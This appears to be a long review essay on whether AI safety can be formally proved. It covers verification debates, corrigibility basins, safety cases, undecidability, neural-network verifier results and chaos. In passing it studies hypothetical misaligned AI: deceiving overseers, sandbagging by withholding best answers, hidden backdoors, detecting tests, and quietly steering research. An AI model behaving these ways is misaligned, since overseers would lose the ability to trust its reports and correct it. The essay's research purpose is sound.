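Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected AI to develop gradually. He told AI Impacts that systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and that researchers would find the causes instead of patching the symptoms. He pointed to the large amount of research on fairness that began once people noticed AI systems could be unfair. Companies kept using those systems in the meantime, and he thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm.

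He also thought that if AI did cause extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people first, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system deceiving people in a less harmful way. But catching an earlier deception helps only if researchers can tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the system to hide its deception better.

In the 2019 discussion, Shah cited crash tests for cars and wind tunnels for rockets as evidence that engineers get most of their confidence from testing. Another participant replied that engineers begin with a design they have good reason to think is safe, then test it to catch mistakes and effects they overlooked. They also add a margin, for instance by making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody working on AI knows which quantity to double. His reply seems right about bridges and weakens the analogy with cars,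 but it too is an argument for understanding, not specifically for proof.

### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects to what advocates of formal verification promise, but he still wants the method to be part of a portfolio of safety research. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million programmers use to test Python code on randomly generated inputs.

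He considers it hopeless to reason formally about a model's weights. Even a very small language model has a few billion of them, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the weights as exact real numbers would simplify the problem but make the conclusions irrelevant, because computers round. In a common 16-bit format, for example, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048, so adding 1 to 2,048 a thousand times still gives 2,048, but adding the thousand ones together first gives a total of 3,048. A proof can allow for rounding by widening its ranges a little, so the number of weights is the bigger obstacle.

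Omohundro agrees that this kind of proof is impractical for the networks behind today's chatbots, so he would check a system's proposed actions instead. Max Tegmark offers another answer in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automated method analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. His team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof covers the new code, not the original network, and it was possible because everyone agrees on what addition is.

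Hatfield-Dodds next objects that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. Omohundro replies that every branch of engineering simplifies the world. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave, and where attackers can get in only through digital channels, a proof about the software is enough. This reply works for chips, which people design to be predictable, but Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger argument about people and living cells. Listing threats is also how one would begin to write a specification, so the two sides could work together for quite a while before they had to disagree.

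In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds went further and called it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. He praised monitoring systems while they run, but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. But monitoring is still useful when the guarantee is conditional. The proof about the robot arm, for example, assumes that workers move at no more than 2 metres per second. A sensor that stops the arm when someone starts to run checks that assumption, which the proof can't do.

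Finally, he criticizes the proposal to have AI write verified tools instead of building generally capable AI. He welcomes more verified software but doubts that explicit programs will outperform machine learning at what it does best, so companies would still have a reason to use opaque systems. He also thinks a tool is easy to turn into an agent, because a short program can repeatedly ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and carry out the answer.

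Omohundro's answer is the proof-checking hardware he and Tegmark proposed. He thinks the problem would be simpler if dangerous AI needed vast data centres, which governments can regulate, but he worries that models small enough for a phone may soon be able to do harm. He thereby concedes much of the objection, because the hardware protects only the equipment that contains it, and the owner of a phone and a cheap robot doesn't have to install it.

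### Theory in cryptography and in deep learning

Advocates of proof often cite cryptography. Sceptics answer that, in practice, people who defend computer networks improve their defences gradually rather than seek airtight guarantees. They add that theory has guided deep learning much less than it has guided cryptography.

The difference arises because cryptographers can choose schemes that suit a proof, as Goldwasser and her colleagues did with signatures, while deep learning engineers keep whatever works. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes a network's weights in whichever direction reduces its errors fastest. Pfau points out in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that mathematicians can prove this method finds the best solution efficiently when the errors form a single bowl, with one lowest point and no other dips to get stuck in. The errors of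 today's models usually don't have this shape, so engineers have trained them successfully without a proof that applies to them.

Geoffrey Irving is more hopeful about theory. In an October 2025 keynote, which Edmund Lau and colleagues wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, he argued that all of public-key cryptography depends on a few ideas, chiefly that some operations are easy to carry out and hard to reverse. Researchers had by then put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches, so someone from another field might still find an idea of that kind. He compared simplified theories of AI to the spherical cows of physics jokes, because they are deliberately inaccurate. Researchers then have to test whether the results hold in real training.

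The record of deep learning is good evidence that engineers can make systems capable without much theory, but weaker evidence that they can make them safe that way. When a network performs badly on a task, its developers can usually see the problem and try something else. They have no such warning of a flaw that appears only after release.

### Whether small errors grow or shrink

Much of the disagreement is about what happens when a system is almost right. Irving described two extremes, which he called Adversaria and Basinland. He borrowed the idea from the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 described five possible worlds that differ in which unproved assumptions about computation are true.

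In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Optimisation produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. Closing 999 of 1,000 gaps would prevent most accidents but would not stop a system that looks for the last one. Partial solutions may even do harm by making people feel safe.

In Basinland, alignment is still hard, but a system that starts out close enough to right tends to get better. It is named after the *basin of attraction*, a region from which everything moves towards the same place, as rain anywhere in a valley runs down to the river. Paul Christiano gave the best-known argument that such a basin exists. Suppose an AI system wants what its overseer wants but has only a rough idea of what that is. It still knows that the overseer would like it to understand better, so it should help the overseer correct it and build successors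 that are easier to correct. Researchers call a system that accepts correction *corrigible*.

To put this in symbols, let *e* be the distance between what a system aims at and what its overseers want. A basin exists if there is a limit *E* and a number *r* below 1 such that

*whenever e is less than E, one round of correction leaves an error of at most r × e.*

If *r* is one half, ten rounds reduce the error about a thousandfold. The developers only have to get within *E* at the start, rather than get everything right.

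*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a post from December 2025, argues that correction stops working too soon, as it does for builders who test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake. They can find and fix every leak that shows up there, but the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, which lake tests can't reproduce. The builders have to estimate how hard the waves will hit and how fast the parts will corrode, and design for both.

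The AI equivalent of the storm is a system that has helped to run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it acts as it does. Suppose it has behaved well because it imagines what a supervisor would approve of, but it cares about that approval only while it believes the supervisor knows more than it does. Nothing looks wrong until it knows more than any supervisor. Training makes this sort of flaw harder to find, because the easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train on examples of it, and developers can't tell whether that removed the cause or taught the system to pass the test.

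Correction reduces only the part of the error that people can detect. Suppose the detectable part starts at 10 and the hidden part at 2, and each round of correction halves the detectable part. After five rounds, the detectable part is about 0.3 and the hidden part is still 2, even though the measured error fell every round.

The post's conclusion that the step-by-step path is "near guaranteed to fail" is much less secure than the ship argument. It comes from imagining many flaws that could pass every available test and judging roughly how likely they are, and the post concedes that someone looking for flaws may overestimate the danger. Ships also do cross oceans, and their builders use conservative estimates and tests of individual parts, without a proof that the ship will survive.

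Irving said that nobody knows which world we are in, and that how people train and use AI may help determine which one it is. We could also be in Basinland without knowing it. Even there, developers would need monitoring and a plan for incidents, because the systems could still fail without working against anyone. He favoured research that would help in either world, such as reading a model's internal states. He thought that if alignment turned out to be fundamentally hard, evidence of that would still be valuable, because governments could use it to decide how much time is needed.

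### Safety cases

Pfau works on the alignment team at UK AISI, which uses *safety cases* as a middle ground between tests and full verification. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model is safe to use on a certain range of problems", and splits it into smaller claims that researchers can try to prove or measure.

With debate, the theorem would be that the debaters are honest at any *equilibrium*, a state in which neither can do better by changing strategy. Experiments would then have to show that training has reached one. Without the theorem, the experiments would show only that training has stabilized, not that the debaters are honest.

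Convergence is hard to measure because a model's score stops rising both when training converges and when the model is exploration hacking, meaning that it holds back its best answers. Pfau suggests making small changes to the weights, chosen using singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, and checking whether performance holds up. He admits that his team is far from having the results this would need. He also suggests searching inside the model for inputs that are close to ordinary ones but would make it behave badly.

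Over many uses, a model could choose answers that are each reasonable but together steer a research project away from a particular direction. Making the model choose at random among equally good answers would prevent this, but answers in ordinary language or code have far too many possibilities for this to be done exactly. Pfau's team has therefore considered training the model in a game where its choices only have to look random to a limited set of tests. Ammann worried about the same freedom of choice when she proposed accepting only answers that are provably the only correct ones. Random choice would allow much more useful work than Ammann's proposal, but the protection would be only as good as the tests.

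The value of a safety case depends on which of Irving's worlds is real. In Basinland, a rough measurement showing that training came close to the equilibrium might be enough. In Adversaria, a deceptive model would try to fake that measurement, and a sound theorem about equilibria would not protect against this.

### What the law could require

None of these methods helps if companies have no reason to use them. Some people expect market pressure to make AI safe, because customers won't trust it with important work until it is reliable. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) partly agrees, but argues that society can't rely on markets and institutions alone because they adapt more slowly than AI is advancing.

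Tegmark would write the normative claim into law. In *Provably Safe AI*, he proposes making AGI illegal unless its developer can give provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The comparison supports the weaker, quantitative requirement, because drug companies estimate a medicine's risks from trials rather than prove it safe. This works partly because a drug can't tell that it is in a trial. An AI system might be able to tell that it is being tested, in which case a bound based only on tests would be weak evidence of its behaviour after release. So a regulator who wanted a number would also have to ask for the argument behind it, which a safety case provides. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably expect every developer of superintelligence to fail such a requirement today, even if it didn't demand proof.

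## Whether undecidability and complexity rule out safety proofs

Several papers argue that mathematics rules out proofs of AI safety. If they are right, a regulator can't reasonably ask for one. Most of these papers rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), for example, proposes teaching students that this theorem means guarantees about "aligned" AI behaviour can never be total. The theorem is correct, but it concerns methods that work on every program, and engineers only need proofs about the programs they use.

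### Rice's theorem

The theorem builds on the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a program eventually stops on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. If one could, someone could use it to write a new program that reads the text of any program and checks whether that program stops when given its own text. The new program then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, the new program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so the algorithm can't exist.

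Rice's theorem covers non-trivial properties of what a program does, such as never printing a certain word, but not properties of its text, such as having fewer than 100 lines. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't.

*For any non-trivial property of what programs do, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.*

Suppose an algorithm could decide which programs are harmful. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that runs T on I, ignores the result, and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful part only if T stops, so the algorithm's answer about it would reveal whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The same argument works for other non-trivial properties, with a suitable program in place of the harmful part.

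### Applying the theorem to superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction to argue that nobody can guarantee to contain an AI far more intelligent than people. The paper says containment requires a function that takes the AI's program and its input, the state of the world, and determines whether running the program will harm humans. No function can do this for every program and every input. The paper then assumes that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and concludes that the best possible check would still have a small but positive error rate.

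*On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI uncontainable, still notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". This is also the main objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The response points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. A person could carry out any program with pencil and paper, but people choose what to work on for reasons.

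A proof can sometimes cover even a system that runs arbitrary programs. Suppose the hoist controller takes its commands from a computer that may run any program. There is no general way to decide whether the computer will ever send the command to start motor A. But the controller's proof covers every sequence of commands, so the two motors are still never on together. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because every system of this kind has that property, which makes it trivial among them. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification because it handles only restricted programs, but in this design only the controller has to be restricted. Nobody has an equally precise specification for "harms humans", but that isn't a problem of computability.

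In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) propose a filter of this sort. A "judge" function checks each output, and if an output fails, the system replaces it with a harmless default. They want the AI always to stop, since otherwise the judge may never get an output to check. Language models always stop because developers limit the length of an answer, but an agent that calls a model repeatedly may not, so Melo and colleagues would add a step counter. This makes sense for a system that relies on a judge, but safety in general doesn't require a system to stop. The hoist controller, for example, can run for years, and its proof covers each step.

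A checker also doesn't have to settle every case. It can approve only programs that come with a valid proof, though this means rejecting some safe programs. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the checker's axioms and does harm only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless. But Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove their own consistency, so the checker could never approve it. Writing a program that is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, as CSER observes, and an engineer who wanted a safe program would write a different one.

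Undecidability also depends on unlimited memory. A computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ possible states, so in principle one could trace everything it might do. Melo and colleagues point out that this would take a much bigger computer, so the practical obstacle is the amount of computation.

### Why checking a neural network can take so long

An ordinary neural network finishes after a fixed number of operations, so someone could check it by trying every input. Even a 100-bit input would require about 10³⁰ trials. Complexity theorists study whether much faster methods exist.

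Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A few of these can encode a puzzle. Suppose there are two switches, *a* and *b*, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and exactly one should be on. Consider a network that calculates

*ReLU(1 − a − b) + ReLU(a + b − 1) + [a − ReLU(2a − 1)] + [b − ReLU(2b − 1)].*

The first term is 1 when both switches are off, and the second is 1 when both are on. The network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, so the bracketed terms add a penalty unless each input is exactly 0 or 1. The output is therefore 0 only when the inputs solve the puzzle, for example when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. If both inputs are one half, the bracketed terms make the output 1.

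Suppose the puzzle also requires *b* to be on if *a* is, and *a* to be on if *b* is. These two conditions contribute ReLU(*a* − *b*) and ReLU(*b* − *a*). The puzzle then has no solution, and the output never falls below 1. So proving that this network's output is always positive amounts to proving that the puzzle can't be solved.

The same construction works for any number of switches and for conditions that each involve three of them. Such puzzles are *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a proposed solution is easy to check, and a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of NP. Deciding whether any input makes a ReLU network break a rule is therefore also NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, credit this result to the paper that introduced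 the verifier Reluplex. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the problem is hard even with one layer. A bad input is easy to check once found, but nobody knows how to give a short proof in every case where no bad input exists.

Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems. AI systems have proved new results in complexity theory in 2026, but this question is still open. A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm what people who build verifiers already assume, but it wouldn't show that any particular network is hard to check. Turing's and Rice's theorems don't depend on any such conjecture, so no new result can undo them.

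NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and many others are manageable. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that included 100 networks encoding random puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 switches. Three verifiers solved all of them.

### What current verifiers can prove

With each ReLU fixed as on or off, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, but *n* units have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Leading verifiers therefore begin by overapproximating each layer's values with a range. If the ranges are too loose to settle the question, they split the problem into two cases, one with a chosen unit on and one with it off, and calculate tighter ranges for each. A *complete* verifier continues until it reaches an answer or runs out of time, while an *incomplete* one may stop at "unknown".

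The table gives results from 2025 for α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won that year.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Outputs stay within limits over ranges of five inputs | 139 proved and 47 refuted, out of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around versions of one sentence gets the same label | 433 proved and 647 refuted, out of 1,080 |
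| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 doesn't change the label | 125 proved, out of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values don't change the label | 17 proved and 1 refuted, out of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet-16 is about 2,000 times bigger than the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about it. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, and the people who set the transformer problems also removed the easy ones. These transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

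*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports similar successes on control problems. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 questions about adaptive cruise control, proving 34 properties and refuting 16. Memory is a practical limit, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a single very wide layer whose weights alone take 4 gigabytes. They reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks by dividing the weights between two graphics processors, without changing the calculated bounds.

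The properties are a more serious limit than the sizes. In the sentence classifier, a separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that labels those numbers. If a user phrases a sentence in a way the researchers didn't anticipate, its numbers may fall outside the ranges the proof covers. All the properties in the table are much narrower than "never gives harmful advice".

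Some researchers have begun to prove things about language models themselves. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about a model's internal workings on one input to a small neighbourhood of inputs, for models on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which are very small by current standards. Covering all inputs is much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that only observes a model's answers must, in the worst case, try every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. A verifier may do better if it also uses the weights or if it covers only texts with a simple structure.

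### Behaviour that an inspector can't find

A developer can also deliberately make a network hard to check. According to Aaronson, Goldwasser and others argued in a 2022 paper that, for certain kinds of machine-learning model, a developer can plant a backdoor that nobody could detect in a feasible amount of time, even with all the weights. Like Rabin's theorem, the result depends on certain problems being hard, though it doesn't depend on factoring being hard. Other researchers have since found technical problems in the paper, and Aaronson thinks more work is needed to resolve them. He still expects that, in the worst case, cryptography can hide some facts about a network's behaviour.

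If so, an inspector can prove only so much about a finished network from someone they don't trust. Suppose a fast method could prove from the weights of any clean network that it had no backdoor. A sound method would never produce such a proof for a network with a backdoor, so running it would distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones, and the cryptographic result rules that out. But the developer knows how they built the network and might be able to supply a proof with it, as with proof-carrying code. A gatekeeper that checks each action doesn't have to find the backdoor.

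Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center has asked how much a record of the training process would help an inspector, and whether a summary about as long as the model would help just as much. Aaronson has a possible counterexample, in which making the summary seems to require factoring a large number.

These results are about deliberate concealment. They don't show that ordinary training produces behaviour this well hidden. However, an AI system that helped train its successor could have both the ability and a reason to hide something.

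### Explanations weaker than proof

ARC is looking for something between tests and proofs, often called *heuristic explanations*. These explain how a network works in a way that justifies an estimate of its behaviour but doesn't rule out error. Suppose a network fails only when two of its units are on together, and each is on for one input in a thousand. With no known connection between the units, a reasonable estimate is one failure per million inputs. Learning that both units respond to the same part of the input might raise the estimate to as much as one in a thousand. New information can overturn a heuristic explanation in this way, but not a correct proof.

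The estimate could still be very useful, because a million random tests could easily miss a failure this rare, while someone who understood the two units would know about the risk. Aaronson reports that ARC has been working on methods that can compete with sampling by using a network's internal structure to estimate its average output.

Such methods can work only if networks have explanations to find. Paul Christiano's *no-coincidence conjecture* is that they do, at least in one artificial setting. The setting is a network with random weights that takes 40 yes-or-no values as input and produces 20 outputs. An input is bad if it makes all 20 outputs negative. If each output is negative about half the time, independently of the others, an input has about a one in a million chance of being bad. There are about a trillion possible inputs, so we should expect about a million bad ones. A network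 with none would be an extreme coincidence unless something in its structure explained it.

The conjecture is that every network without a bad input has evidence of this that a computer can check quickly, and that at least 99% of random networks have no such evidence. The evidence doesn't have to be a proof, because up to 1% of random networks could have it too, even though almost all random networks have bad inputs. This allowance makes the conjecture plausible even though short proofs probably don't always exist.

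Aaronson is sceptical, and suspects that when a network has no bad inputs, the reason may usually be inscrutable. Christiano first stated the conjecture for random logic circuits, because some random neural networks give almost the same output for every input, which makes the question meaningless. Aaronson and Dunbar's theorem identifies which very wide networks avoid this problem. ReLU networks avoid it only if one subtracts a suitable constant from each unit's output. Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that the evidence exists, not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time. It also compares networks with random ones, although trained networks are far from random.

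### Recent claims that alignment is impossible

Several recent papers claim much broader impossibility results, and their significance depends on which systems the theorems cover. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends Rice's theorem to agents that interact with an environment. The extended theorem applies to methods that must judge every agent in a very general class, so it doesn't rule out a proof about a particular agent in that class.

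The most ambitious of these papers, Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), argues that no verifier can be infallible, complete and fast all at once. For machines of limited size, he uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which concerns statements that hold in every finite structure, of any size. But an AI system runs on particular machines, and he concedes that certifying one fixed finite system is decidable, though possibly infeasible. Existing verifiers already work within the limit he describes by sometimes returning "unknown".

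He also claims that no algorithm can decide whether a safe system will still be safe after it next modifies itself, and therefore that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting guarantee. His theorem assumes a rule for modification that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Yudkowsky's imagined AI, which proves each rewrite safe before making it, doesn't meet that assumption if its proofs are sound, because it never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, however much it changes. The theorem also assumes that two programs that behave identically will still behave identically to each other after each is modified, which is unrealistic for a system that rewrites its own code.

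Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervising a general AI takes another general AI, which needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a supervisor can be as simple as the 300-line Metamath checker if the AI has to supply the proofs.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes an AI that submits a new version of itself to a checker for approval. The paper constructs a candidate that predicts the checker's decision and is good if rejected and bad if approved, so no checker can judge it correctly. But a checker that approves only proven improvements will reject this candidate, so its only error is to miss an improvement. The paper acknowledges that its result about checkers is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, and it includes a theorem on how to restore guarantees.

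The theorem in *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), which treats safety checking as a problem of complexity, is more likely to apply to real networks. Yao assumes that an AI architecture can produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs, and counts a system as safe only if no input leads to a catastrophe. Checking safety is then as hard as proving that one of the switch puzzles has no solution. This fits what is known about ReLU networks, but it shows only that some networks are hard to check, and developers can choose to build others. Yao's wider conclusion, that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the engineering sense, doesn't follow. α,β-CROWN proved 139 properties of the collision-avoidance networks, although those networks are small.

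In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) instead studies how many messages people and AI systems must exchange before they roughly agree on how good the outcomes of their tasks are. For one person, one AI system and one task, the number of messages his method needs grows in proportion to the number of possible task states, which is about 10¹⁵ if 50 yes-or-no facts describe a state. He also proves that the number of messages must become unmanageable when there are too many tasks or participants. This is a good reason not to try to teach an AI system every human value in full detail, but it doesn't limit proofs about a narrower specification.

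Nayebi draws a similar conclusion in his slides for a UK AISI conference, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* (2025). He recommends a small set of values centred on keeping people able to switch the system off. He calls short time horizons a "decidable island", where an auditor can efficiently check that the system is safe for the next few steps. The auditor would have to repeat the check as the system continued to act.

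## How sensitivity to initial conditions limits prediction

Some systems follow exact laws but magnify tiny differences in their starting state so quickly that nobody can predict them far ahead, even with more computing power. This makes it hard to prove an AI safe when the proof depends on where such a system will end up. Nayebi's auditor avoids this problem by checking only a system's next few steps.

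### Lorenz's discovery

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, was running a simplified 12-variable model of the atmosphere on an early computer. To repeat part of a run, he typed in numbers from a printout. The new run matched the old one at first, then drifted away until the two had nothing in common. The printout gave fewer decimal places than the computer stored, so he had entered 0.506127, for example, as 0.506, a difference of about one part in 4,000. According to the American Physical Society (APS), Lorenz had thought such a difference was like a small puff of wind, unlikely to affect the large-scale weather. Popular accounts date the discovery to 1961, but *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) places it several years earlier.

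Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic nonperiodic flow*, found the same behaviour in just three equations, which describe a fluid heated from below:

*dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.*

Here *x* is the speed at which the fluid turns over, and *y* and *z* describe how its temperature varies. Nothing in the equations is random, yet in Lorenz's calculations every solution was unstable to small changes and almost none repeated. He had only numerical evidence for this, but in 2002 Warwick Tucker proved that the equations are chaotic, using a computer program that kept track of every possible rounding error.

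### Why precision buys so little time

*Sensitivity to initial conditions* means that tiny differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially. The *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby trajectories separate. If the initial error is δ₀, then while the error remains small,

*error after time t ≈ δ₀ × e^(λt).*

Suppose a forecast is useless once its error reaches Δ. Solving for the time gives the *prediction horizon*:

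*T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ₀).*

The prediction horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the initial measurements. For example, if errors double every day and the initial error is a thousandth of what the forecaster can tolerate, the forecast lasts about ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise extend it to about twenty days, and instruments a million times more precise extend it to about thirty.

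Mathematicians call a system chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially and its motion stays within bounds. The bounds matter because exponential growth alone doesn't make a system hard to predict. If two bank accounts earn the same interest and start 1% apart, the gap between them grows exponentially but stays at 1% of the balance, so both are easy to predict. In a chaotic system, the error grows until it is as large as the system's whole range of motion. After that, a forecast is no better than picking one of the system's usual states at random.

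### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how far ahead a ball's path can be predicted on a simplified pinball table. Three disks of radius *R* = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of *L* = 5 cm between them. The ball moves without friction and bounces perfectly, and the player wants to keep it among the disks.

Consider two possible paths towards a disk, parallel and a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. If the ball strikes at an angle θ from head-on, the difference in angle is *d*/(*R* cos θ). A bounce doubles this difference, since the ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived. The paths then spread apart over at least the distance *L* before the next disk, so their separation becomes at least

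*2L × d/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) × d = 5d.*

The uncertainty therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, after 12 bounces it is at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball might hit the next disk in the middle or miss it completely. Making the initial uncertainty a million times smaller would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces, because 5⁹ is almost two million.

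Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because he thinks quantum mechanics makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than an atom's width. Twelve is not a fundamental limit, because something as heavy as a pinball can be placed more precisely than that. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ m, ten million times finer. But this adds only about ten bounces, and the atomic roughness of real disks would spoil the prediction sooner, so the correction hardly changes his conclusion.

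A proof about the ball's path that uses a sound overapproximation has to include every position the ball could reach, and that range also widens at least fivefold per bounce. After about a dozen bounces, the range no longer excludes much. But an engineer could still prove that the ball never leaves a table with solid walls, since that doesn't depend on its path.

### Sensitivity, randomness and errors in the model

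A wrong forecast doesn't show that a system is chaotic. On Heninger's table, launching the ball twice from exactly the same state would produce the same path. The path is hard to predict because it is hard to measure that state accurately enough, though better measurement helps a little.

If the disks instead kicked the ball in a genuinely random direction, identical launches would produce different paths. Even with perfect measurement of the launch, the best possible forecast would be a set of probabilities.

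A forecaster might also have the wrong equations, and would then need a better model. If the disks have a radius of 2.1 cm but the model uses 2.0 cm, the forecast can go wrong at the first bounce, however accurately the forecaster knows the launch.

Real systems often combine all of these, and chaos magnifies random disturbances and errors in a model just as it magnifies errors in the starting state. A safety proof has to handle each differently, using a set of starting states wide enough to include the true one, probabilities or a range of possibilities for anything random, and a model that allows everything the real system can do.

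### Which systems are chaotic

Because researchers know the equations of fluid motion well, they can show that many fluids move chaotically. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives the weather as the classic example and adds solar storms, which come from turbulence in the sun's atmosphere. Laboratory work has also found chaos in single neurons and small neural networks, although the same neurons can behave regularly in other conditions.

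Chaos is suspected but not confirmed in many other systems. AI Impacts considers it likely in markets and in food webs with many species, and possible in some traffic. But it is hard to tell whether an animal population fluctuates because of its own dynamics or because of changes in the weather. Researchers can seldom distinguish chaos from noise in recordings of a whole brain's electrical activity.

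How much chaos limits prediction also depends on how quickly errors grow. The slow churning of rock in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks errors in predicting it are unlikely to grow much in under 100,000 years, so chaos there would not hinder planning for the next century. For chaos in neurons, errors typically take less than a second to grow much.

### How far ahead people can forecast the weather

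Meteorologists have long put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early global model doubled every five days.

In 1969 Lorenz suggested why better instruments might not extend the limit indefinitely. Errors in small features of the weather, such as a single cloud, grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from features 500 km across to features 1,000 km across, half that time to spread from 250 km to 500 km, and so on down. The total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … days, which never exceeds ten, however small the first error. If the atmosphere works this way, the prediction horizon has a fixed maximum, so it can't keep growing even with the logarithm of precision. Lorenz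 later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out important processes, so it can't establish what the maximum is.

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on decades of past weather. GraphCast is chaotic. When they started it from two nearly identical states, the difference doubled about once a day after the third day. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed. These adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, and they reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average. The forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

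Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the adjustments required knowing the later weather. The adjustments may also have compensated for GraphCast's own errors. When the researchers used the same starting states in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement never exceeded 21%.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested this by adjusting GraphCast instead of the starting state. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state and 80% for adjusting both. Because these reductions are similar, researchers can't tell from a good fit whether the starting state or the model was wrong. Vonich and Hakim now doubt that their earlier result is evidence of a longer prediction limit, because some of the fit may be overfitting, which means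 the adjustments match one particular sequence of weather but don't apply more generally.

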